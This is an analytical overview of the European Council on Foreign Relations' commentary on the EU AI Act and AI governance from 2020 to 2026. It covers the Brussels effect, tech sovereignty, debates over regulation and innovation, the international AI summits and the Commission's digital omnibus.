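# European Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the EU AI Act and AI governance

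## ECFR, the AI Act and the terms of the debate

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) is a think tank that studies European foreign and security policy. Since 2020 its analysts have written regularly about artificial intelligence, particularly the AI Act, the European Union law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. They ask how such rules affect Europe's position among the United States, China and other powers, while lawyers and civil-rights groups tend to ask whether the Act protects people and whether companies can comply with it.

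### The think tank and its authors

Fifty founding members set up ECFR in 2007, with the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, the former German foreign minister Joschka Fischer and the Dutch campaigner Mabel van Oranje as chairs. George Soros's Open Society Foundations and four other backers provided the initial funding, according to *ECFR*, a note by the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis on her website. ECFR is easily confused with the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. ECFR says it has no connection to the EU's institutions, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, is one of its donors.

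ECFR has over 90 staff and offices in Berlin, London, Madrid, Paris, Rome, Sofia and Warsaw, with smaller posts in Brussels and Washington. A Council of more than 350 politicians, officials, business leaders and academics promotes its ideas in national debates. Much of ECFR's technology research has come from its European Power programme, created in 2015 to study what limits the EU's global influence. By mid-2026 ECFR also ran an initiative called Geoeconomics and Tech alongside its six programmes.

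Five analysts recur in the writing on technology:

- José Ignacio Torreblanca, a political scientist and newspaper columnist, ran the Madrid office from 2008 to 2025. He now leads an ECFR project on defending the EU from technological coercion. Coercion here means pressure by one state on another's policy through threats to trade, technology or security.
- Giorgos Verdi led ECFR's research on technology and geopolitics. He has since moved to Open Markets Institute Europe, where, according to Open Markets Institute's *Giorgos Verdi*, he works on market power and competition in the digital economy.
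- Ulrike Franke, a senior policy fellow in ECFR's Paris office, wrote her doctorate on military drones and works on defence, AI and the future of warfare.
- Julian Ringhof, a former ECFR policy fellow, studied mechanical engineering and technology policy and was a visiting expert in the Commission's digital department.
- Tobias Gehrke covers geoeconomics for ECFR, meaning the use of trade, finance and technology as instruments of state power.

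Four of the five trained in political science or international relations, and none of their biographies mentions a law degree. This probably helps explain why they write more about governments and companies than about the Act's individual clauses.

ECFR publishes its analysis in three main formats. A policy brief opens with a summary, argues a case over several thousand words and makes recommendations to governments and EU institutions. A commentary usually responds to an event and takes two to eight minutes to read. The policy alert, the shortest format ECFR (2025) offers, sets out a problem, a response and some context in about two minutes, which leaves room for a judgement but not for much of the evidence behind it.

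ECFR's publications carry a notice that the organisation "does not take collective positions" and that each text represents only its author's views. ECFR therefore has no position on the AI Act, and its analysts can disagree about the law. But ECFR exists to promote common European action in foreign policy, and it describes its work as building coalitions for policy change as well as doing research, so its authors can be expected to disagree much more about how Europe should gain power than about whether it should.

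### Who pays

In 2024 the British charity behind ECFR spent £7.67 million and had an income of £7.37 million, up from £5.00 million in 2020, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history ECFR*. In its 2025 brochures, ECFR reported that 68.62% of its funding came from foundations, 23.76% from governments and public bodies, and 7.62% from corporations.

The brochures name Amazon, Apple, Google, Nokia, Siemens and Telefónica among the corporate donors. All six have a direct interest in how the EU regulates technology, and the three European companies might also gain if Europe bought more from European suppliers. *Our funding*, an undated donor list on ECFR's website, includes Nokia and Telefónica but none of the three American companies. It also includes Luminate, a foundation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam that supports work on digital rights and on holding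 technology companies to account.

Luminate Projects Limited funded two of ECFR's late-2025 texts on European technology policy, and both disclose the funding. Verdi's policy brief *Get over your X* covers reducing dependence on American technology, and Torreblanca's commentary *Thrown under the omnibus* covers the Commission's plans to loosen its digital rules. Luminate is not a neutral party on the power of large technology companies, though the disclosures are not evidence that it shaped the conclusions.

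### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. As a regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states. It binds any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters, and also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. It exempts AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, and so excludes much of what a foreign-policy analyst might mean by "AI and power".

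The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, and the duties grow with the risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *Digital autofocus* (2025), a guide for legal practitioners, calls the model "ambitious but complex". It has four tiers:

- Prohibited practices. Nobody may, for example, score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated part of life.
- High-risk systems. These are AI systems in a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as software that ranks job applicants, or AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device.
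- Systems with transparency duties. A chatbot must make clear to its users that they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else. A spam filter, for instance, faces almost no new obligations.

The Act places most of the obligations for high-risk systems on providers, the companies that develop them or market them under their own name. Before selling a hiring tool, a provider must identify and reduce its risks, check the quality of the data behind it, write technical documentation and make sure a human can oversee it. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this check itself. It must then register the system in an EU database and continue to monitor it once customers are using it. The employer who buys the tool also has duties, but they are lighter.

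General-purpose AI models fit awkwardly into this scheme because the same model can draft a poem or screen a CV. The 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for them. Legislators added one during the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to the gap. Every provider of such a model must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. It must also keep technical documentation and give the companies that build on the model the information they need, although the Act exempts providers of many open-source models from the last two duties.

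Stricter duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the large-scale risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other systems. This gives the Commission direct authority over the largest AI developers, most of which are American.

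The fines have three ceilings. A company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%, and for giving authorities false information it is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller firms, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. Because the percentages refer to worldwide turnover, a company with €100 billion in sales could in principle be fined €7 billion for a prohibited practice, even if little of its business is in Europe.

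The original timetable spread these obligations over three years:

- 2 February 2025: the prohibitions.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for new general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems in the listed uses, the transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2027: the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the deadline for general-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025.

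The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law in force since July 2026, has delayed and amended parts of this scheme. When ECFR writers and their opponents argued in 2024 and 2025 about whether the Act was helping or harming Europe, its heaviest obligations did not yet apply. Companies may well have changed their plans in anticipation, but claims about what the high-risk rules would do were still forecasts.

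### The Brussels effect

Much of the case for European rules as a source of power depends on the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without any treaty or threat. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in a 2012 article and developed the idea in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). *Control-Alt-Deliver*, a 2024 ECFR policy brief by Torreblanca and Verdi, uses the term in much the same way, for the EU's use of its market power to set global standards.

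Bradford's account has five conditions. The EU's market must be large enough that foreign companies will not give it up. Its institutions must have the expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others. They must also regulate something that cannot easily move away. A bank can shift its capital to another jurisdiction, but a company that wants European customers has to deal with them in Europe. Finally, the company must find it cheaper or technically easier to run one product or process worldwide than to keep a separate one for Europe, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

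When all five conditions hold, companies voluntarily apply the EU's rules everywhere. Bradford calls this the *de facto* Brussels effect. The *de jure* effect occurs when other governments adopt similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of EU rules has a reason to lobby its own government for the same standard, so that its domestic competitors bear the cost too.

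The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, shows both effects. Since May 2018, foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU have had to obey it when handling those people's data. This is ordinary legal reach, separate from the Brussels effect. The *de facto* effect began where companies went further than the law required, as when Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. In the same year, Brazil passed a data protection law that closely follows the GDPR, an example of the *de jure* effect.

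Governments had a reason to copy the GDPR. If the Commission declares another country's data protection adequate, personal data can flow there from the EU without further safeguards. Japan added protections for European data to obtain such a decision, which came in 2019. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, so the GDPR's success abroad is a weaker precedent for it than it may appear.

Non-divisibility also varies across the Act. Training a large model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a second one just for Europe, so any testing or documentation the EU requires will cover the same model that is used elsewhere. But a developer can show a chatbot label to users in Lyon and leave it out in Chicago, or withhold a whole feature from the European market. Whether the Act has a Brussels effect therefore has to be assessed separately for each set of duties.

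### Tech sovereignty

The other recurring term in the debate is tech sovereignty, used here interchangeably with digital sovereignty. It means Europe's ability to make its own technology choices without another power being able to cut it off or dictate terms. In a well-known 2020 definition, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described it as "the capability that Europe must have to make its own choices", in line with its own values and rules. The Irish think tank IIEA quotes this definition in *The Misaligned Compass*.

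That definition does not specify the capability, which could be the legal authority to regulate any technology Europeans use, whoever makes it, or ownership or control of the technology itself. Creatives Unite's *Digital sovereignty* places the slogan's usual meaning closer to control, and describes how EU legislators have gradually shifted since 2020 from confidence in legislation towards European-owned infrastructure. Proposals such as the EuroStack, a set of European-controlled technologies from chips and cloud computing to AI, belong to that later phase.

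The EU can have much of the first kind of sovereignty and little of the second. It can write binding rules for AI models that American companies train on American chips, and it did so in 2024. Whether European AI rules increase or reduce Europe's power remains in dispute. They increase it if foreign companies and governments adapt to choices made in Brussels, but reduce it if they hold back European companies that might otherwise supply the technology, or provoke a stronger power into retaliation that Europe cannot withstand. Both could happen at once, and the answer would then depend on which effect is larger.

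## 2020 to 2024: rule-making as a source of European power, and its limits

ECFR's writers on technology started from the belief that regulation was the EU's best means of influencing technology beyond its borders, but would not make Europe powerful on its own. Between 2020 and 2024, as Russia invaded Ukraine and Europe's technology industry fell further behind, they increasingly emphasized the limits of rules.

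### Ethical AI as a European advantage

*Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2020), a collection of ECFR essays edited by Hobbs, presents rule-making as a source of European power, but not a sufficient one. In the introduction, Jeremy Shapiro calls regulatory power the EU's "clearest opportunity", since the EU can use access to its market to spread its rules. But according to the collection's summary, "Referees do not win the game", so the EU must also become a technology power in its own right.

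Shapiro also explains why that would be hard. Europe had no equivalent of Google or of Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Foreign competitors often bought its promising firms, and earlier attempts to create European champions had often failed expensively. It was also unclear whether most member states wanted a common position on technology. One contributor, Andrea Renda, hoped that Europe could compete in the next wave of technology through edge computing, which processes data close to where people use it. That wave was instead generative AI, which depends on very large data centres, and American companies own most of the biggest.

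In the same collection, Franke suggested that a European framework for ethical AI could inspire other governments and force foreign companies to comply. In January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, ECFR published her *Artificial divide*, a policy brief on whether Europe and the United States could cooperate on AI. In it, she reported that many EU policymakers expected ethics to become a selling point, because people would choose AI "made in Europe" as they grew more worried about biased or intrusive systems.

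Franke saw that the hope of profiting from more ethical AI conflicted with Europe's aim of making AI ethical everywhere. The United States is the obvious partner for that aim, but a common transatlantic standard would remove Europe's advantage over its competitors. The commercial idea has never been properly tested, because the high-risk requirements did not yet apply in this period and no customer could choose a product for meeting them. But Europeans took up American chatbots in large numbers after 2022, so a reputation for ethics probably did little to attract customers by itself.

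Her brief also shows how little European governments then thought about AI in terms of power. Between 2018 and 2020, 21 member states published national AI strategies. All discussed ethics, and Denmark and Lithuania made ethical rules their first priority, but very few considered geopolitics. France was the most inclined to do so, and its strategy warned against becoming "digital colonies" of both Chinese and American giants. The French government was also among the most sceptical of Washington. American officials wanted a common front on AI against China, while Europeans mostly measured themselves against American companies.

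Franke therefore recommended starting with non-combat military AI within NATO, which was less contentious, such as software that predicts when an aircraft part will need replacing. The AI Act later exempted military systems, so this cooperation did not require the two sides to agree on civilian regulation.

### Digital alliances and the "fortress of regulation"

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made a common front look more urgent. Three months later, *The geopolitics of technology* (Ringhof and Torreblanca, 2022) argued that the EU and the United States could not counter Russian and Chinese technology strategies unless they compromised with each other. It called for the EU to seek "shared technological sovereignty" with its allies instead of trying to make everything itself. Under this approach, each ally's ability to resist pressure would strengthen the others.

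They regarded the worldwide spread of the GDPR as a success, but partly an accidental one. EU legislators had not fully expected it or thought through its consequences. For the AI Act, Ringhof and Torreblanca wanted legislators to consider the effects on other countries while they were still writing the law. Nor could the EU "sit back and wait" for its rules to spread. Their eight proposals included:

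- a fund to help partner countries write laws on privacy and ethical AI, and obtain EU adequacy decisions on data protection;
- a summit on the democratic governance of technology, ending in a "Brussels declaration";
- stronger regulatory conditions in Global Gateway, the EU's programme for investing in infrastructure abroad;
- closer work with Washington through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which might later admit Japan or South Korea.

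The other four covered election protection, cybersecurity, investment screening and sanctions. The programme differed considerably from the Brussels effect, which requires little from the EU because companies spread the rules for their own reasons. It relied on funds, summits and trained diplomats, which need budgets and cooperative partners. The American part was especially fragile. Zach Meyers wrote in the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) that by January 2025 observers widely thought the Trade and Technology Council had lost momentum, and that it would probably not survive Donald Trump's second term.

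In ECFR's *The fight for Europe's digital future*, Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament and of ECFR's Council, raised a different worry, that the AI Act might damage European industry. The essay is undated, but its contents place it in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before the EU adopted the NIS2 cybersecurity directive that December, since Maydell called for the directive's "swift adoption". She was then responsible for the AI Act in the Parliament's industry committee, so she was trying to influence a law that she was also helping to write.

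Maydell did not oppose the Act, but she warned that the EU should not become "a digital fortress of regulation". She wanted "robust but realistic" standards for high-risk systems, more influence for start-ups over technical standards, and an ambitious use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. She also wanted a definition of AI in line with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The final Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, and its definition closely follows the OECD's. Whether the Act's standards are realistic was still disputed when it entered into force.

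### Three dilemmas in *Control-Alt-Deliver*

Weeks before the 2024 American presidential election, Torreblanca and Verdi brought these arguments together in *Control-Alt-Deliver*. They describe the EU as equal to Washington and Beijing in setting regulatory standards but far behind them in power. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Torreblanca and Verdi blame a narrow approach that separates technology from foreign policy, and propose a "digital grand strategy" to deal with three dilemmas.

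The innovation dilemma is that light rules may attract investment but leave rights unprotected, while strict or inconsistent rules may slow companies down. The EU has only 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", young companies valued at over $1 billion. On trends at the time, 20% of European businesses would use AI by 2030, against an EU target of 75%. Torreblanca and Verdi propose removing duplicate rules, applying the rest consistently and expanding regulatory sandboxes, but not repealing or delaying the AI Act. They also want the EU to complete its capital markets union, a long-running project to let savings and investment move easily between member states, and to release more of the €13 trillion in European pension and insurance funds for technology. They propose new institutes, modelled on Germany's Fraunhofer network, to help ordinary businesses adopt the resulting technology.

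The economic security dilemma is that imported technology is cheap and quick to obtain but lets the supplier put pressure on the buyer. China, which supplies 71% of Europe's gallium and 45% of its germanium, restricted exports of both metals, which are used in chips, in 2023. Dependence on an ally carries risks too. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-production machines, stopped some exports to China under American pressure. The authors accepted that this may have served Europe's interests but wanted Europe to make such decisions itself. They called for a Critical Technology Industry Act within the new Commission's first 100 days, but the Commission did not propose one in that time. They also called for more public money, possibly through joint borrowing, and for "Tech Clubs" of countries that would coordinate export controls and guarantee one another supplies.

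The global influence dilemma is how Europe can keep setting standards while more governments treat technology as a source of power. Torreblanca and Verdi call the Brussels effect "more an artefact of the recent past" than a description of the present. They note that the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had chosen different approaches to AI from the EU's to encourage innovation. They expect more countries to follow, some for the same reason and others because they lack the resources to run such a complex system. Large technology companies were also holding products back from Europe instead of adapting them for the whole world.

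They proposed adding diplomacy to regulation. An EU ambassador-at-large for digital affairs would lead specialists in the EU's delegations abroad, and Global Gateway would fund AI, chips and quantum technology as well as cables. They also wanted a single international digital strategy, which the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published in June 2025.

The authors call their brief optimistic because they think Europe can ease all three dilemmas without giving up its rules. Doing so depends heavily on reforms that European governments have put off for years. Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova observed for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, that European politicians have found it easier to add to the digital rulebook than to build a single market for digital services or give start-ups better access to risk capital. The authors do not explain why governments would now find these reforms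 easier.

### Did regulation cause the innovation gap?

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the case against EU technology rules in his September 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness. In a passage reproduced in Collison's *Draghi on Europe*, he counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Many of the laws are precautionary, telling companies in advance how to behave in order to prevent possible harms. His example is the AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power.

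Draghi described the ambitions behind the GDPR and the AI Act as praiseworthy but feared that the laws' complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. A developer that trains a model on personal data, for example, may have to satisfy both laws and deal with different authorities for each. Draghi used harsher language in public, saying of the legislation, "We are killing our companies", as ANSA (2024) reported.

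A year later Draghi gave a more specific figure, citing research that found the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU companies compared with American ones. In the same speech, published in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said that the AI Act's first rules, including the bans, had taken effect "without major complications". But he wanted to pause the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were clearer, Pinsent Masons reported. The 20% figure is the most concrete evidence in his case, but it measures only the price of one input under one law. It doesn't show how much of Europe's lag that price explains, or what effect the AI Act has.

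Torreblanca and Verdi present a reply that draws on Anu Bradford, whom they consulted for the brief, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP. Some regulation encourages investment by making the business environment more predictable. The EU's divided markets and scarce capital may also explain the American lead better than recent laws do. Around €300 billion of European savings goes to the United States each year. American AI companies had received $335 billion in investment, while Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had each struggled to raise $500 million. Comparing a whole industry with two companies is lopsided, but the difference in available capital is real.

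Timing also supports this reply. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant well before the GDPR applied in 2018, so neither it nor the AI Act can explain why Europe had no equivalent. ECIPE is a critic of EU regulation, but its paper *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* gives insufficient investment as the chief reason for the gap between the European and American information and communications technology (ICT) sectors, with regulation as another key factor.

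The brief's most striking statistic does not show which of the two explanations is right. The EU's share of the world ICT market fell by almost half, from 21.8% in 2013 to 11.3% in 2022. The whole fall came before the AI Act became law, and the Commission proposed the Act only near the end of the period. But the GDPR applied from 2018, for roughly the second half of the period, and companies had been preparing for it since its adoption in 2016. The two end points alone do not show whether the decline sped up after 2018. And if the 2013 figure includes British companies, part of the fall reflects the United Kingdom's departure from the EU.

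The explanations are also hard to separate. Investors may avoid European start-ups partly because they expect regulation to slow them down, and some of what companies experience as regulation is the fragmentation of rules between countries. The first barrier on Draghi's list, as Lawfare summarises it, is the cost of dealing with different national systems for protecting intellectual property. A single EU regulation can reduce that cost if it replaces 27 national laws, or increase it if national authorities apply it differently or governments add their own requirements.

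The evidence supports Torreblanca and Verdi on the origins of the gap. It opened too early for the AI Act to have caused it, and capital and market size are strong explanations. Their case is weaker as a defence of keeping the rules, because the Act could still widen the gap, particularly for small companies that cannot spread the cost of compliance over many customers. But removing rules may not close the gap, although the Commission now appears to believe that deregulation will help, according to Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank.

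### Does the Brussels effect hold for AI?

The claim that the Brussels effect is fading has held up fairly well for governments. In May 2026, *AI Governance and Geopolitics*, a Centre on Regulation in Europe study that had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, reviewed AI policy in the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Singapore and similar countries. It found that they typically relied on guidelines and existing law instead of new AI legislation. These countries have little control over the large foreign developers, and strict rules could put their own smaller companies at a further disadvantage. South Korea is an exception. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, places heavier duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does on high-risk ones.

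Writing for the Centre for European Reform, Meyers argues that the Brussels effect on companies depends on how much Europe imports, so slow growth need not end it. The EU takes about 30% of the world's services imports, and Meta and Apple earn 22% and 24% of their revenue in Europe. A carmaker that dislikes EU rules can send its cars elsewhere, but a digital service that leaves Europe just loses those customers, because it can already serve everyone else at almost no extra cost. The revenue shares somewhat overstate the EU's importance, since Apple's "Europe" segment also includes India, the Middle East and Africa.

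Meyers accepts that companies sometimes make products only for Europe, especially when they think a rule makes the product worse for users. Microsoft sold a version of Windows without its media player in the EU after an antitrust case, and Meta limited its paid, ad-free subscriptions for Facebook and Instagram to Europe. He thinks the larger danger is badly made law, which would give foreign governments less reason to copy the EU. The withheld products are also weak evidence about the AI Act in particular. Meta delayed its social network Threads in Europe because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and Apple cited the same law when it delayed its AI features there in 2024.

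Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives reasons to expect the AI Act to have less influence abroad than the GDPR. A company can easily sell different AI applications in different countries, particularly when they are part of a car or a medical device. The Act also consists largely of procedures and leaves many of the standards for later, so other governments have no finished model to copy. Crum expects them and the EU to learn from one another's experiments and borrow what works.

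Crum acknowledges that this is a forecast from theory. It is more convincing for applications than for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Crum expects the AI market to be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms, but so far only a handful of companies train frontier models, and these models are hard to divide by market.

Technical standards are similarly ambiguous evidence. Meyers notes that 81% of the standards of CENELEC, a European standards body, are identical to global ones, and counts this in favour of the Brussels effect. But CENELEC often adopts international standards, so some of the overlap may come from Europe following the rest of the world.

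The most direct data on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the AI disclosures of almost 3,000 firms. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that nearly half of the firms that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other non-EU country. Foreign companies are therefore paying attention to the Act, but those that sell in the EU have to deal with it anyway, so this does not show a Brussels effect. Researchers would have to establish whether those companies also apply the EU's requirements to customers outside the EU.

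American state laws are a better test of whether other legislators are following Europe. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. CERRE notes that the law's definitions parallel the AI Act's categories of general-purpose models and those with systemic risk. New York later brought its own law closer to California's. But California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's and the same as in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CERRE places the state laws broadly in the tradition of Biden's policy, which Trump abandoned at the federal level.

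Some European influence may still have reached California indirectly, since the Biden administration coordinated its AI policy with the EU. Developers that already had to document their safety work for Brussels also had less reason to resist a similar duty at home, which is how EU rules spread in Bradford's theory. The resemblance alone does not prove either. It is at least as likely that legislators on both sides of the Atlantic were responding to the same models and the same warnings about them.

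Colorado's 2024 law more closely resembled the core of the AI Act. It used the term "high-risk AI systems" for software that helps make decisions in areas such as employment, education and housing, and required developers to manage the risk of discrimination. After objections from industry and the federal government, Colorado first delayed the law and then, in May 2026, removed its risk-management and impact-assessment duties. It had been the American law most like the EU's high-risk rules, but it lost much of that resemblance before the EU rules had applied to anyone. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since delayed those rules.

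## 2025 to 2026: AI summits, American pressure and the loosening of the AI Act

After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, ECFR's writers largely gave up hope of common technology rules with Washington. They turned to defending the EU's existing rules, just as the EU began to loosen some of them.

### Two warnings about Trump and the technology firms

In *Glitch in the matrix*, an ECFR commentary from December 2024, Torreblanca and Verdi predicted that Trump and Elon Musk would remove restrictions on American technology companies at home and promote their interests abroad. They expected an early clash over Musk's social network, X. The Commission was investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. On AI, they expected Trump to repeal Joe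 Biden's executive order, undermine the work of the OECD and the G7, and press Europe harder to restrict technology exports to China.

Their answer was to keep building common AI standards with willing partners such as Brazil, India and Japan. American companies would find these standards hard to ignore if enough of the world adopted them. They also suggested that Europe could sell less chip-making equipment to China, as Washington wanted, in return for progress on regulating social media or American investment in the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary framework for AI developers.

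A month later, in ECFR's *Big tech, Donald Trump, and “techno-imperialism”* (2025), Torreblanca argued that the EU should separate platform regulation from trade and security. JD Vance had warned during the election campaign that the United States could drop its support for NATO if the EU regulated X, which Torreblanca called blackmail. This position is hard to reconcile with the earlier bargain, because the EU cannot easily offer chip export controls in exchange for digital rules and then object on principle when Washington ties tariff cuts to them.

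Torreblanca understood why European leaders feared a confrontation, but thought giving way could do more harm than they expected. The EU risked becoming a "digital colony" if the American government protected companies that defied EU law. Political interference through the platforms could also polarise European politics and encourage far-right movements to dispute elections they lost, perhaps in Germany that February. No such unrest followed the German election, but the failed forecast does not weaken his argument about sovereignty, which concerns who decides whether EU law applies in the EU.

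Both commentaries are mostly about social media and free speech and contain little about the AI Act. They correctly predicted American pressure, which continued after Musk left the government in May 2025. That August, Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital "taxes, legislation or regulations" (CSIS, *The New Containment Doctrine*). The French think tank Ifri (2026) describes a systematic deregulation campaign aimed at both the United States and Europe. Torreblanca and Verdi were less accurate about the companies. In December 2024 they thought most American technology firms were unlikely to join an openly anti-EU agenda, but in January Meta's Mark Zuckerberg accused the EU of "institutionalised censorship" and asked Trump for protection.

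### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

The international AI summits were an obvious place to look for the partners Torreblanca and Verdi had in mind. The British government held the first, a closed meeting about the most capable models, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending agreed on the need for joint action on the safety of these models.

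In Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to define the level of risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These promises have had limited practical impact, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. By early 2026, several of the companies had still not published the safety frameworks they had pledged.

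President Emmanuel Macron gave the Paris summit of February 2025 a much wider agenda, including work, culture and energy use. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* notes that the event was also an attempt to present Europe as a leading developer of AI. Sixty countries signed the final declaration, but Chatham House's *After Paris* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain refused. Torreblanca and Verdi had called the summit a "prime opportunity" for the EU to find partners. The EU did find partners, but their number did not persuade the United States to join them.

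Herman Quarles van Ufford, a Dutch diplomat seconded to ECFR, responded to the summit in a policy alert, *Regulate or stagnate* (2025). He accepted that the American case against overregulation "holds true in broad terms", but thought the global AI market suffered from too few common rules, not too many. He argued that companies faced a patchwork of national rules and principles, and that shared standards would give large firms and start-ups clear conditions and let them compete on equal terms.

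Quarles van Ufford recommended that the EU press ahead with investment in data centres and use its large stores of industrial data. He also wanted it to keep investing in the UN's work on AI and to work on AI governance with allies and "middle powers", countries with real influence but far less than the United States or China. He named Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, all of which had signed in Paris. In his view, the Paris signatures laid "a foundation for widening regulations on AI".

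The alert is too short to show that differences between countries' rules cost companies more than strict rules do. It also doesn't specify how strict the common rules should be, and governments can usually agree more easily on weak ones. The next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, produced a weak agreement.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the Delhi summit as a shift from safety towards spreading and adopting AI. The United States signed the final declaration this time, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7, but signing committed it to very little. The text refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. IAPS points out that the declaration, unlike those from Bletchley Park and Seoul, did not mention frontier AI. Companies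 also made milder promises than before, agreeing to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages.

The Delhi summit weakens the idea that the Paris summit was a foundation for wider regulation. More governments reached agreement in Delhi than in Paris, but they agreed on less. The countries Quarles van Ufford had named as partners had other interests too. India, for example, wanted to build its own AI capability. Of these countries, only South Korea had adopted a binding AI law resembling the EU's.

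Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) adds that middle powers do not control chip supply chains, which limits their autonomy in AI. This lack of control limits their ability to build models more than their ability to write rules, but a government that depends on American chips may hesitate to adopt rules that Washington dislikes.

His narrower advice, to work with a few countries at a time, has held up better. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted little progress on governance in Delhi and described smaller and regional meetings as more promising. At the summit itself, Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, proposed a network of middle powers including Europe and India. As described in the Daily Excelsior's *EU, India can forge strong AI partnership*, the network would promote the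 trustworthy use of AI and reduce dependence on the dominant powers, but it was not a plan for common legislation. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### *Thrown under the omnibus*

By the time of the Delhi summit, the EU was already revising its own rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of two proposals to amend several laws. One covered data, privacy and cybersecurity, and the other, the Digital Omnibus on AI, covered the AI Act. Five days later EU representatives presented the package to the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He was not satisfied, and linked any cut in the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to a weakening of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

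Lutnick's reaction is the main evidence in *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary Torreblanca wrote for ECFR shortly afterwards. Torreblanca welcomes the removal of overlapping rules but argues that the package weakens protections in the name of simplification and will leave Europe more exposed to American coercion.

Torreblanca argues that by promising to simplify, the Commission accepts the American accusation that Europe lags because it regulates too much. He blames market barriers and the outflow of savings instead, as he did in his 2024 brief with Verdi. He adds that the "28th regime", a single set of rules that companies could choose instead of 27 national ones, was still missing. But the accusation is not only American, since Torreblanca himself traces the package to the Draghi report and to pressure from European business.

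He then argues that the package damages what makes EU rules attractive abroad, which is the EU's commitment to putting rights and social goals before commercial interests. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, had already warned that deregulation could erode the EU's credibility in setting norms. On the other hand, a lighter law might appeal to governments such as Britain's and Japan's that had chosen a different approach. The harm from delay is clearer, because other countries cannot learn from high-risk rules that nobody has yet applied.

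Torreblanca considers poor enforcement the real weakness of EU digital policy, and says the EU must enforce its rules before it can tell which ones to simplify. Under the GDPR, cases against large American companies stall in Ireland, where many of them have their European headquarters. DSA enforcement is slow and uneven, and political considerations weaken the Commission's credibility in enforcing the DMA.

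None of these examples comes from the AI Act, whose main high-risk rules did not yet apply in 2025, so companies could not have broken them. This strengthens his point about evidence, since the Commission proposed changing the rules before anyone had seen them work, but it weakens the complaint about enforcement, because authorities could not enforce requirements whose technical standards were unfinished.

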